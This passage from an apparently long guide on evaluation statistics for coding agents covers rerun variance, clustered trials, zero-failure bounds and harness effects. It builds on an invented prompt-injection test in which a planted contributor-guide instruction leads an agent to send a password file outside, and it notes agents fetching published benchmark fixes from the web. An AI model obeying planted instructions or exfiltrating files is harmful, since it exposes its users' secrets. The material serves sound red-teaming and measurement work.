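A team needs benchmark accuracy when it reruns a fixed set of tasks after every update to check whether something broke, but it needs generalized accuracy when deciding whether to hand its repairs to the agent. The tester in the invented example also needs generalized accuracy, because the tester's claim covers the company's routine repairs in general.

### How much reruns vary

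In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between reruns on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the same harness with nothing changed. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have measured a five-point gain.

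Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, did not remove the spread. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one repair, two zero-temperature runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

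Scores vary more between reruns when a test has fewer tasks. The median standard deviation across the twelve configurations was 1.5 points, and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If the company's tasks were about as variable as SWE-bench's, the same agents would have a standard deviation of roughly 4 points on 60 tasks and 7.5 points on 20. Two runs of an unchanged agent on 20 tasks could easily differ by 10 points.

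Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from their measurements that an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain on the 500 tasks requires about 9 runs per agent. A 1-point gain requires 36. These numbers apply only to benchmark accuracy, and even 36 runs would not show that the gain holds on 500 other tasks. The researchers used harnesses that keep the whole conversation, whereas Claude Code and Codex shorten long ones, and they did not measure how shortening affects the spread.

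Results can also vary a great deal between identical runs of a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These results cover only one task, so even 113 runs would not show which agent is better at machine learning in general.

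Part of this variation may come from the provider. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but the hosting service could still change the software or the load behind those names while the runs were in progress. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) limits this problem by mixing the configurations in one queue, so that they share the same machine load and time of day. A tester who runs agent A on Monday and agent B on Thursday can't separate the agents from the days. (The spread between reruns is also the yardstick for deciding whether a change of harness made a difference.)

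### Success at least once, and success every time

When testers run each task k times, they can report the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once (pass@k) or every time (pass^k). If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. The benchmark's figures are the averages of these probabilities over all tasks.

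DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost always and others almost never.

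For the same reason, the 67% success rate given earlier for an attacker with five attempts holds only if each attempt has the same 20% chance of success on every task. If the attack always works on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes.

The at-least-once rate is useful to someone who can recognise a good result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, even though three attempts were too few to rank the agents. They first had to reject the runs that broke the task's data rules. Only ten of 312 runs did, but those included the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the top scorer would often have kept a run that broke the rules. The every-time rate is more informative for an agent that works overnight with nobody to choose among its attempts.

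In a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency directly. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task and found that consistency was low even in the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

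An agent that fails everything gets a perfect score on this measure, so the pass rate should be reported alongside it. The measure also scores agents too high when there are few runs, because an agent whose success on each run was a coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs. The tasks were customer service conversations and questions that require browsing and file handling, so the exact values don't carry over to command-line work.

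Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why consistency across runs matters in practice. Two agents may both complete 70% of tasks, but one may always fail on the same 30% while the other fails on a different 30% each time. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't do this for the second. A single run of each agent would produce the same score and hide the difference.

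### Why 20 tasks run five times are not 100 trials

The company now runs its 20 tasks five times each, and A succeeds in 60 of the 100 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. But five runs of an easy task mostly give the same result, so they add less information than five independent trials would.

Statisticians describe this with the within-task correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0, a rerun is worth as much as a new task. At ρ = 1, it adds nothing. With m runs per task, the design effect is

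1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 100 trials are worth about 29 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 18 points.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding agent of that name, reported six runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agent solved 17.94% of tasks on an average attempt and 23.89% at least once in two attempts, so it solved 11.99% on both, which implies a correlation of 0.60. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for search agents on GAIA, one of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study. Because this range is wide, testers should estimate ρ from their own reruns.

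The variance of the average score over n tasks, with T runs of each, has two parts:

(variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (n × T).

More runs reduce only the second part. For a pass rate of 60% and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives these approximate 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Design | Trials | Margin for the same tasks | Margin for new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
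| 20 tasks, once each | 20 | ±14 | ±21 |
| 20 tasks, 5 times each | 100 | ±6 | ±18 |
| 20 tasks, 50 times each | 1,000 | ±2 | ±17 |
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | ±6 | ±10 |

Running each of the company's 20 tasks five times makes it much easier to tell whether an update changed anything on those tasks. But for predicting performance on other repairs, 1,000 trials on 20 tasks are worse than 100 trials on 100 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues derive this rule, but earlier in the same paper they give a confidence interval that divides by the total number of trials, as if all trials were independent. For the company's data, that formula would produce the misleading margin of 10 points.

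The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to average the runs of each task and treat the averages as the data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) does this when comparing two configurations on five tasks with three repeats. The analysis has five paired observations rather than 15, and the resulting interval for the difference includes zero.

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of trials, testers should use as many tasks as they can. That is right if the tasks already exist, but a company that has to build them may save work by building fewer and running each one several times. To get a margin of error of 10 percentage points for a pass rate near 50%, it needs about 96 tasks run once, or about 65 tasks run five times if ρ is 0.6. The second design needs about 230 more runs, but if each task takes 40 hours to build, as Feng and colleagues' long tasks did, it saves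 around 1,200 hours of work.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared, across ten agent benchmarks, fourteen ways of choosing a subset of tasks when a benchmark is too expensive to run in full. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the full benchmark. Asking a language model to pick difficult tasks is better for finding failures. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, the agent failed 53.0% of the tasks the model chose and 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. A tester who uses a language model to select difficult tasks shouldn't report the result as a failure rate.

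Comparing two agents requires a separate sample-size calculation. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates, from 178 coding tasks, that detecting a 2-point difference between two separately run agents takes 1,184 tasks with two runs each, or 296 tasks with eight runs each. Both figures are calculated on the assumption that the agents have no true difference on any task. If a new agent does better on some tasks and worse on others, going from two runs to eight will reduce the number of tasks needed by less than a factor of four.

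Pairing results by task can make a smaller test sufficient. In the invented comparison, the attack succeeded against A on 12 of 60 tasks and against B on 21. If it succeeded against both agents on ten of those tasks, then it succeeded against only A on two and only B on 11. An exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.02, which is the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If only four tasks overlap, the split is 8 to 17 and the p-value is 0.11. The totals are identical in both cases, so readers can't make this check if a report publishes only totals. When a test is too small to be conclusive, the wording in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* is a good model: "no difference was detected", which doesn't claim that the agents are equal.

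Keller and colleagues recommend analysing all trials together with a generalized linear mixed model. In a typical version, the log-odds of success on a trial equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the difficulties are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model jointly estimates the agent's ability, each task's difficulty and how much difficulty varies between tasks. For 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging did.

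A mixed model can also show differences between sets of questions with equal scores. NIST describes two sets on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The questions about tables varied widely in difficulty, but the models answered each one consistently. The questions about logical fallacies were more alike in difficulty, and the answers to each one were less consistent. A mixed model requires more assumptions, however, including one about the shape of the difficulty distribution. Twenty tasks from three repositories are too few to check that shape, and they may also cluster by repository, so the company is probably better off with plain task averages and a wide interval.

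### No failures in 60 trials

Suppose the vendor changes agent A, and the tester repeats the attack once on each of the 60 repair tasks. This time A never sends the password file. The observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 60 clean trials is (1 − p)^60. At a true rate of 1%, that is 55%, so an agent that leaks once in a hundred attempts would more often than not pass this test without a blemish. At 5%, the probability is 4.6%. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

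(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The tester can therefore report 0 failures in 60 trials, with an upper limit of about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, here 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 4.9% limit is one-sided, whereas the usual two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to 6.0%, so the report should state which one it uses. Neither means there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test.

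The calculation assumes that the tester's check catches every leak. If it catches only 80%, the upper limit on the real leak rate rises to 4.9 / 0.8, or about 6.1%. If A opened the contributor guide in only 40 of the 60 trials, all 60 still count towards the limit on how often A leaks during routine repairs. Only those 40 show whether A resists the instruction after reading it, and with no leaks in 40 trials, the upper limit is 7.2%.

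Reruns are especially easy to misread when no run fails. A tester who ran 20 tasks five times each and saw no leak might enter 0 of 100 in the formula and report an upper limit of 3.0%, which treats all the runs as independent. The correlation between runs of the same task can't be estimated from these data, because every outcome is the same. The cautious solution is to count each task once. Zero leaking tasks out of 20 gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the share of tasks on which at least one of five runs leaks, and the rate per run can't be higher than that share. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 and a standard model for clustered counts (the beta-binomial) lowers the limit on the rate per run to about 7%, but the assumption has to come from outside the test.

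### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit doesn't say how much safer an agent looks after a clean test than before it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers that question with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Under the elevated-risk hypothesis, the harm rate is p_u. Under the acceptable-risk hypothesis, it is a lower rate, p_s. For n independent trials without a harmful result, the ratio is

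Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. When this ratio is near 1, the test barely changes the odds.

If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995. Sixty clean trials multiply them by 0.74, which would lower a 50% belief in the elevated rate to about 43%. It takes 138 clean trials to halve the odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms, along with the number of clean trials needed to bring the 95% upper limit down to the elevated rate.

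| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds to a tenth | Clean trials for a 95% upper limit at the elevated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs to cut the odds to a hundredth. If the elevated rate is 1%, that takes 915 trials with no failures.

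The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate of harm, so any fixed budget has a rate below which a result with no failures can't certify safety. Kaur puts this boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000, assuming that at most 100,000 trials are feasible and using the lenient standard of halving the odds. That assumption is generous for command-line agents, because at ten minutes per trial, 100,000 trials would take one machine almost two years of continuous running. For a team that can run 1,000 independent trials, the boundary is about 1 in 720.

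The method only weighs two chosen failure rates against each other, which the word "certify" can obscure. After 458 trials with no failures, the evidence favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by ten to one. Yet the 95% upper limit is still 0.65%, so the same data don't show that the rate is as low as the acceptable 0.5%.

Kaur also claims that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In the main example, with 520 trials and a 1% rate, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. But both results in that example are evidence for the lower rate, because an agent with a 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 trials. The comparison doesn't justify calling an agent safe on the basis of a clean benchmark when a real failure has been observed. A single reproduced failure still proves that the agent can do the harmful thing, and Kaur accepts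 that no clean result can settle that question.

### Independent trials from a representative sample

These formulas assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true in security tests because testers tend to write a few attacks and then produce variants of them. Kaur notes that with 25 variants per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the same loss as in the company's reruns. If the tester in the invented example put one identical instruction into all 60 contributor guides, the test covers 60 tasks but only one attack. Its 4.9% limit can apply to that instruction across similar repairs, but the test doesn't show how results vary between instructions. Attempts are even less independent when an attacker revises each one after seeing the last, and Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial however many attempts it contains.

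A published count can be impossible to interpret if the report leaves out the unit. Kaur's example is the safety document for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Outside readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what a user would experience, because the document doesn't give their number.

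A clean result is also worthless if the test couldn't have caught an unsafe agent. Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the two harm rates with the probabilities that this particular procedure produces a harmful result under each hypothesis. If those probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 at any sample size. Testers can check for this by running the test on a positive control, an agent they already know to be vulnerable. If the planted instruction never works on that agent either, the 60 clean trials are weak evidence about A.

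Representative sampling is the more demanding assumption, because more trials cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample. A clean result bounds the harm rate in the population the trials were drawn from, and Kaur points out that it places no bound on a different population unless something links the two. Kaur compared the wording of two chatbot safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the queries come from ordinary users and an attack benchmark should differ from ordinary use.

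Isbarov and colleagues' live pipelines are a clearer example for command-line agents, because several agents resisted an attack in a pull request's description but not in a configuration file. A tester who tried only descriptions on one of those agents could have collected 1,000 clean trials and reported an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit would have been correct for descriptions, but the agent would still have followed the attacker's instructions in the configuration file.

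## Testing whether a result holds when the harness or settings change

Every trial in the invented test ran agent A in one harness with one permission mode. A reader may use the same model in another harness, and a reader with the same harness will soon have a newer version of it. Testers can measure whether a pass rate or an attack success rate stays the same after such a change, but they have to separate its effect from the ordinary variation between runs.

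### The rerun as a yardstick

The procedure is short:

1. Fix the model version, the tasks, the machine, the network rules, and the limits on time and steps.
2. Run the original configuration twice, with nothing changed.
3. Run the same model in the other harness, twice if the budget allows, and mix the trials from both harnesses in one queue.
4. For each pair of runs, count the tasks whose outcome differs, and note which way each one changed.
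5. Compare the difference between the harnesses with the difference between the reruns.

If the new harness changes A's pass rate by 6 points and a plain rerun changes it by 5, the tester has no good reason to attribute the 6-point change to the harness. Comparing results task by task helps because two harnesses can have the same pass rate but succeed on different tasks. It also shows the direction of the changes. A worse harness mostly turns passes into failures, while after a rerun roughly as many tasks change from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

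Step 1 requires deciding what belongs to the harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) compared harnesses on medical tasks. The study held the model, serving software, context length and deadline constant, but let each harness keep its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and output limits. This division is right for choosing between finished products. To find out why one product does better, a tester has to switch single mechanisms on and off inside one harness, as *MedicalHarness* also did.

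### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, carried out the most careful version of this procedure for coding agents. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two are full products with long system prompts, separate tools for reading and editing files, and automatic shortening of long conversations. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a shell, and a trial ends if the conversation exceeds the model's context window.

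The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set had the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and the other had 447 of the easier ones. All seven models attempted the harder set, and four also attempted the easier set.

No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the remaining model. At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as a rerun, while switching the model changed 26%.

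The larger set compares three pairs of harnesses on each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. A larger difference in either direction is therefore unlikely in those eight, which is a stronger conclusion than "no difference was detected". Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

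The reruns also prevented at least one false discovery of a harness effect. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some harness effects were real, though. OpenCode had the largest deficit with Qwen3.8-27B, coming 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. It had the largest lead, 14 points, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, where it passed 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20.

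Liu and Han traced much of the deficit to the limit on the length of a single response. When Claude Code hits this limit, it prompts the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its 447 trials with Qwen3.8-27B ended with a response cut off by the limit. All but one failed, most without changing any files. Raising the limit on the affected tasks lifted OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 of 146 trials, but that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Dropping every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its trial still left OpenCode 3 to 5 points behind, so the limit is a plausible cause but doesn't explain the whole deficit.

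This deficit showed only in the direction of the changed outcomes, not in how many changed. In the first round of runs on the larger set, the harness swaps, including those with the 8- and 9-point gaps, changed between 9% and 16% of outcomes, and a rerun changed 13%.

Small test sets can miss large harness effects. Liu and Han calculate that running 45 tasks once in each harness would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, running the company's 20 tasks once in each harness would give different results on about three tasks. The standard exact test needs at least six differences in the same direction to reach significance, so the company would have to run each task several times in each harness.

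Costs differed more clearly between harnesses than pass rates did. On the hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With some other models, the costs of the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed by less than 10%.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Wang and colleagues write the average score of model m in harness h on one run as

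score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε.

The average over all models, harnesses and runs is μ. The model effect, α_m, is how far this model's average is above or below μ, and the harness effect, β_h, is how far this harness's average is above or below μ. The interaction, γ_mh, is how much better or worse this pairing does than expected from the model and harness effects together. The variation between reruns is ε.

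Four of Liu and Han's scores on the larger task set illustrate the calculation. The DeepSeek figures are averages of two runs, and each Qwen figure comes from one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Change from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | +1.8 |

The four scores average 78.7%. Qwen averages 74.7% over the two harnesses, so its model effect is −4.0 points. OpenCode averages 76.85% over the two models, so its harness effect is −1.85 points. Without an interaction, Qwen in OpenCode would score 78.7 − 4.0 − 1.85 = 72.85%. It scored 70.1%, so the interaction is −2.75 points. In a two-by-two table the interaction is the same size in every cell, and here it is positive for Qwen in mini-SWE-agent and for DeepSeek in OpenCode.

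An average can be badly misleading when the harness and the model interact. Mini-SWE-agent leads by 3.7 points on average over these two models, but its lead is much larger with Qwen, and DeepSeek does worse with it than with the other harness. The gap between the models also depends on the harness, with DeepSeek leading Qwen by 2.5 points in one and 13.5 in the other.

The 90% interval for the change runs from −12.3 to −6.1 points with Qwen and from +0.4 to +3.2 with DeepSeek, so the interaction is unlikely to be noise. It is less certain that the direction reverses on this task set, because the DeepSeek difference is not significant once Liu and Han correct for testing several pairs. A careful report would say that OpenCode's deficit with Qwen did not appear with DeepSeek.

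This is also the sharpest contrast among their four models on the larger set, so it is weak evidence of how large interactions usually are. Wang and colleagues give a broader estimate from five models, five harnesses and three runs of 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. For finding facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. The design can be applied to command-line agents, but the percentages shouldn't be, because these were smaller models with openly available weights and the tasks included few of the things programmers do.

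### Why other studies find much larger effects

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite: for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. Their evidence includes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

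They also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, with two runs of each combination. A model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while scores within a harness varied by 2.5 to 5 points across models. A different model came first in each harness.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general office and software tasks. The best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models, and 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B.

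Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, report that results varied more with the model than with the harness. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in its vendor's own harness and in Terminus-2. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

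Much of the disagreement over whether the model or the harness matters more comes from which models each study tested. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which guarantees a wide range of performance. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models less than a point apart on a public leaderboard, which nearly guarantees a narrow one. Neither ratio applies to agents in general. A company choosing between two leading models is closer to Zhang and colleagues' case, and one considering a much cheaper model is closer to Shi and colleagues'.

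Part of the absolute size of the harness effects comes from variation between runs, since Yao and colleagues evaluated each combination only once. If their scores vary between reruns about as much as SWE-bench scores do, after allowing for the number of tasks, seven identical harnesses would show a gap of about 5.5 points between the highest and lowest scores. Harness-Bench gives partial credit, which may make its scores steadier, but gaps of 5 points among seven single runs are still weak evidence that the harnesses differ. A gap of 39 points is much stronger evidence, because it is far larger than the estimated variation between reruns.

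Noise doesn't explain the results of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues either. Their two runs of each combination never differed by more than 1 point. That is a surprisingly small difference, because given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs on 100 tasks should typically differ by about 4 points.

The design of the harnesses more likely explains their result. The weakest had no retries, no shortening of the conversation and no recovery from errors, while the strongest checked its work at each step. All were limited to 50 steps per task, and in the logs the weakest often ran out of steps after finding a plausible repair. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and one of their models needed an average of 141 for a hard task in mini-SWE-agent.

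Tight limits can create a harness effect where none existed. Liu and Han show this by rescoring finished trials as if the agent had been stopped after about 7,900 tokens of output. Without that limit, their three harnesses had scored between 82.7% and 82.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, simply because some harnesses lead the model to write more. (An agent that knew about the limit might have behaved differently.)

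Large gaps also come from unequal adapters, the code that connects each harness to a benchmark. A poor adapter can make a good harness score badly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Before blaming a harness for a very low score, the tester should read a few failed trials to check that the agent received the task properly and that its answer reached the scorer. In two of Wang and colleagues' four task types, harnesses differed much more in how often they delivered an answer than in how good the answers were.

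Something similar may have happened to Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench. It scored low in two harnesses, Goose (25.9) and Nanobot (34.3), where Yao and colleagues found problems with its choice of tools. Its scores in the other five were within 7 points of each other. The model scored highest with OpenCode in Harness-Bench but lowest with it on Liu and Han's larger set of repairs, so a harness result may not hold even on another set of tasks.

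The models' generation probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. The 34-point gaps come from models released in 2025. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every harness. On the larger set, it passed more than 93% in all three, so no harness could have scored much higher than another. But on the 82 difficult tasks of Harbor-Index, the three strongest models gained the most from their vendors' own harnesses. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. That difference is seven tasks, measured in single runs, and Terminus-2 lacked the image and web tools that some of the tasks needed.

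Established harnesses with generous limits and working adapters usually give similar pass rates, but any one pairing of model and harness can fail. A tester can only find out whether it does by running the pairing that people will use.

### Web access as a confound

Liu and Han discarded their first results because the agents could reach the internet. SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects, so their fixes are public. In 312 of 439 audited trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub. In 152 trials it had searched for the issue or pull request that the task was based on. The Claude models did this in 4 of 445 trials.

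When a DeepSeek or Qwen model fetched the fix, 96% of trials passed, compared with 71% of trials that never used the network. Agents may search more on some tasks than on others, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of looking up the fix, but it is large enough to distort comparisons. A test of Qwen against Claude with network access would partly measure how readily each model looks up answers, and a test of a harness with web search against one without it would have the same problem.

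After the audit, Liu and Han enforced the ban on web access through the network instead of the prompt, so the agents could reach only the model and a local store of software packages. This removed one confound but introduced a smaller one, because OpenCode downloads its file-search program the first time it needs it. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one Qwen model on the hard tasks, although a gap that size on 45 tasks could be chance. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Testers who cut off the network should check each harness for such downloads.

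An offline result also better predicts how the agent will perform on the company's private repositories, where nobody has published the fix. If the deployed agent will use the web for legitimate work, such as reading documentation, the tester can allow selected sites and then search the logs for retrieved solutions.

### Settings within one harness

The same procedure applies when a tester keeps the harness but changes its settings. Liu and Han tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, which passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three unmodified runs. Without the file-editing tools, it passed 36 and 37. With a Claude Code release from a year earlier, it passed 34 at less than half the cost. It also passed 34 without the shell, when it could read and edit files but couldn't run anything.

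The effects of other settings depend on the pairing of model and harness. Turning off the chain of thought lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose slightly. In the harness that Wang and colleagues built for such experiments, removing the planning tool and its instructions lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks from 0.18 to zero. The same change made no clear difference to a Qwen model on those tasks. A claim that a setting "doesn't matter" should therefore name the model.

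### Permission modes and attacks

These experiments measure task completion, and security results probably depend more on the harness. Removing the shell made no detectable difference to the number of repairs. In the invented test, however, agent A could not send the password file to an outside server without a shell or another tool that reaches the network. Removing the shell could therefore cut the attack success rate from 20% to zero without changing the pass rate.

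In Isbarov and colleagues' live pipelines, the result often depended on whether the harness presented the attacker's text as a stranger's description or as the project owner's guidance. One of their attacks also depended on a single permission setting.

For an attack that requires a forbidden action, it helps to split the attack success rate in two:

attack success rate = share of trials in which the agent attempts the action × share of those attempts that nothing blocks.

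Suppose one model attempts to send the file in 50% of trials and another in 10%, and a classifier in the harness blocks four out of five attempts by either model. The classifier lowers the first model's attack success rate from 50% to 10% and the second's from 10% to 2%. It works equally well on both, but the additive formula would show a large interaction because the rates fall by 40 and 8 percentage points. Security reports should therefore give the numbers of attempts and blocks as well as the final rate.

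The split also shows whether the result is likely to hold in a looser permission mode. If agent A never attempted the action, the clean result may well hold. If it attempted the action in 15 trials and the harness stopped it every time, the company is relying entirely on the harness. A test that counts only stolen files would report zero in both cases.

When a harness makes all the important decisions, it can completely hide the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark whose harness handled retries, duplicates and submission, and whose scorer mostly checked the format of the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers let the models make those decisions and compared the submitted data with the correct records,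 the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. A sandbox that blocks all outgoing traffic would also hide the differences between models in a test of the invented attack. Every model would score 0%, which would show that the sandbox works but not which models would resist the instruction.

Testers can check a fixed rule, such as a ban on outgoing traffic, without using the model, by running a forbidden command by hand in the same environment and seeing whether the rule stops it. Testing a classifier that evaluates each action takes many trials, because the classifier may catch one version of a command and miss another, and a blocked agent may try a different route.

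Modes that ask the user for permission are also harder to test, because an automated test has no user and the tester has to script the answers. Approving every request shows what happens when people click through without reading, and refusing every request shows what the agent still does without approval. Real users will usually approve some requests and refuse others, and only a study with people can measure how many they approve.

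A security test that compares Claude Code running a Claude model with Codex running a GPT model changes the model, the harness and usually the default permissions together, so it compares only whole products. Capability scores have the same problem. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 in Codex led Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code by 7.3 points, but by 3.6 points when both models ran in the Terminus-2 harness.

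Running both models in both harnesses, with matching permissions, would separate the causes, if each harness accepts the other vendor's model. Otherwise, the tester can at least run each product in its strict and loose modes and repeat one of those runs unchanged. For the invented test, that means five passes over the 60 tasks, which would show how much of each product's resistance depends on a setting that any user might switch off.

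## Carrying results over to other models and later versions

By the time someone reads the results for agent A, they may be using agent B, or the vendor may have put a newer model into A. Testers can't repeat the whole test for every such reader, but they can rerun the attacks that worked on A against another model with fairly little effort. The transfer rate is the share of those attacks that also succeed on the other model.

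### How to build and read a transfer matrix

In a transfer matrix, each row represents a source model, on which the testers found the attacks, and each column represents a target model, on which they retried those attacks. Each cell gives the percentage of the row's attacks that succeeded on the column's model.

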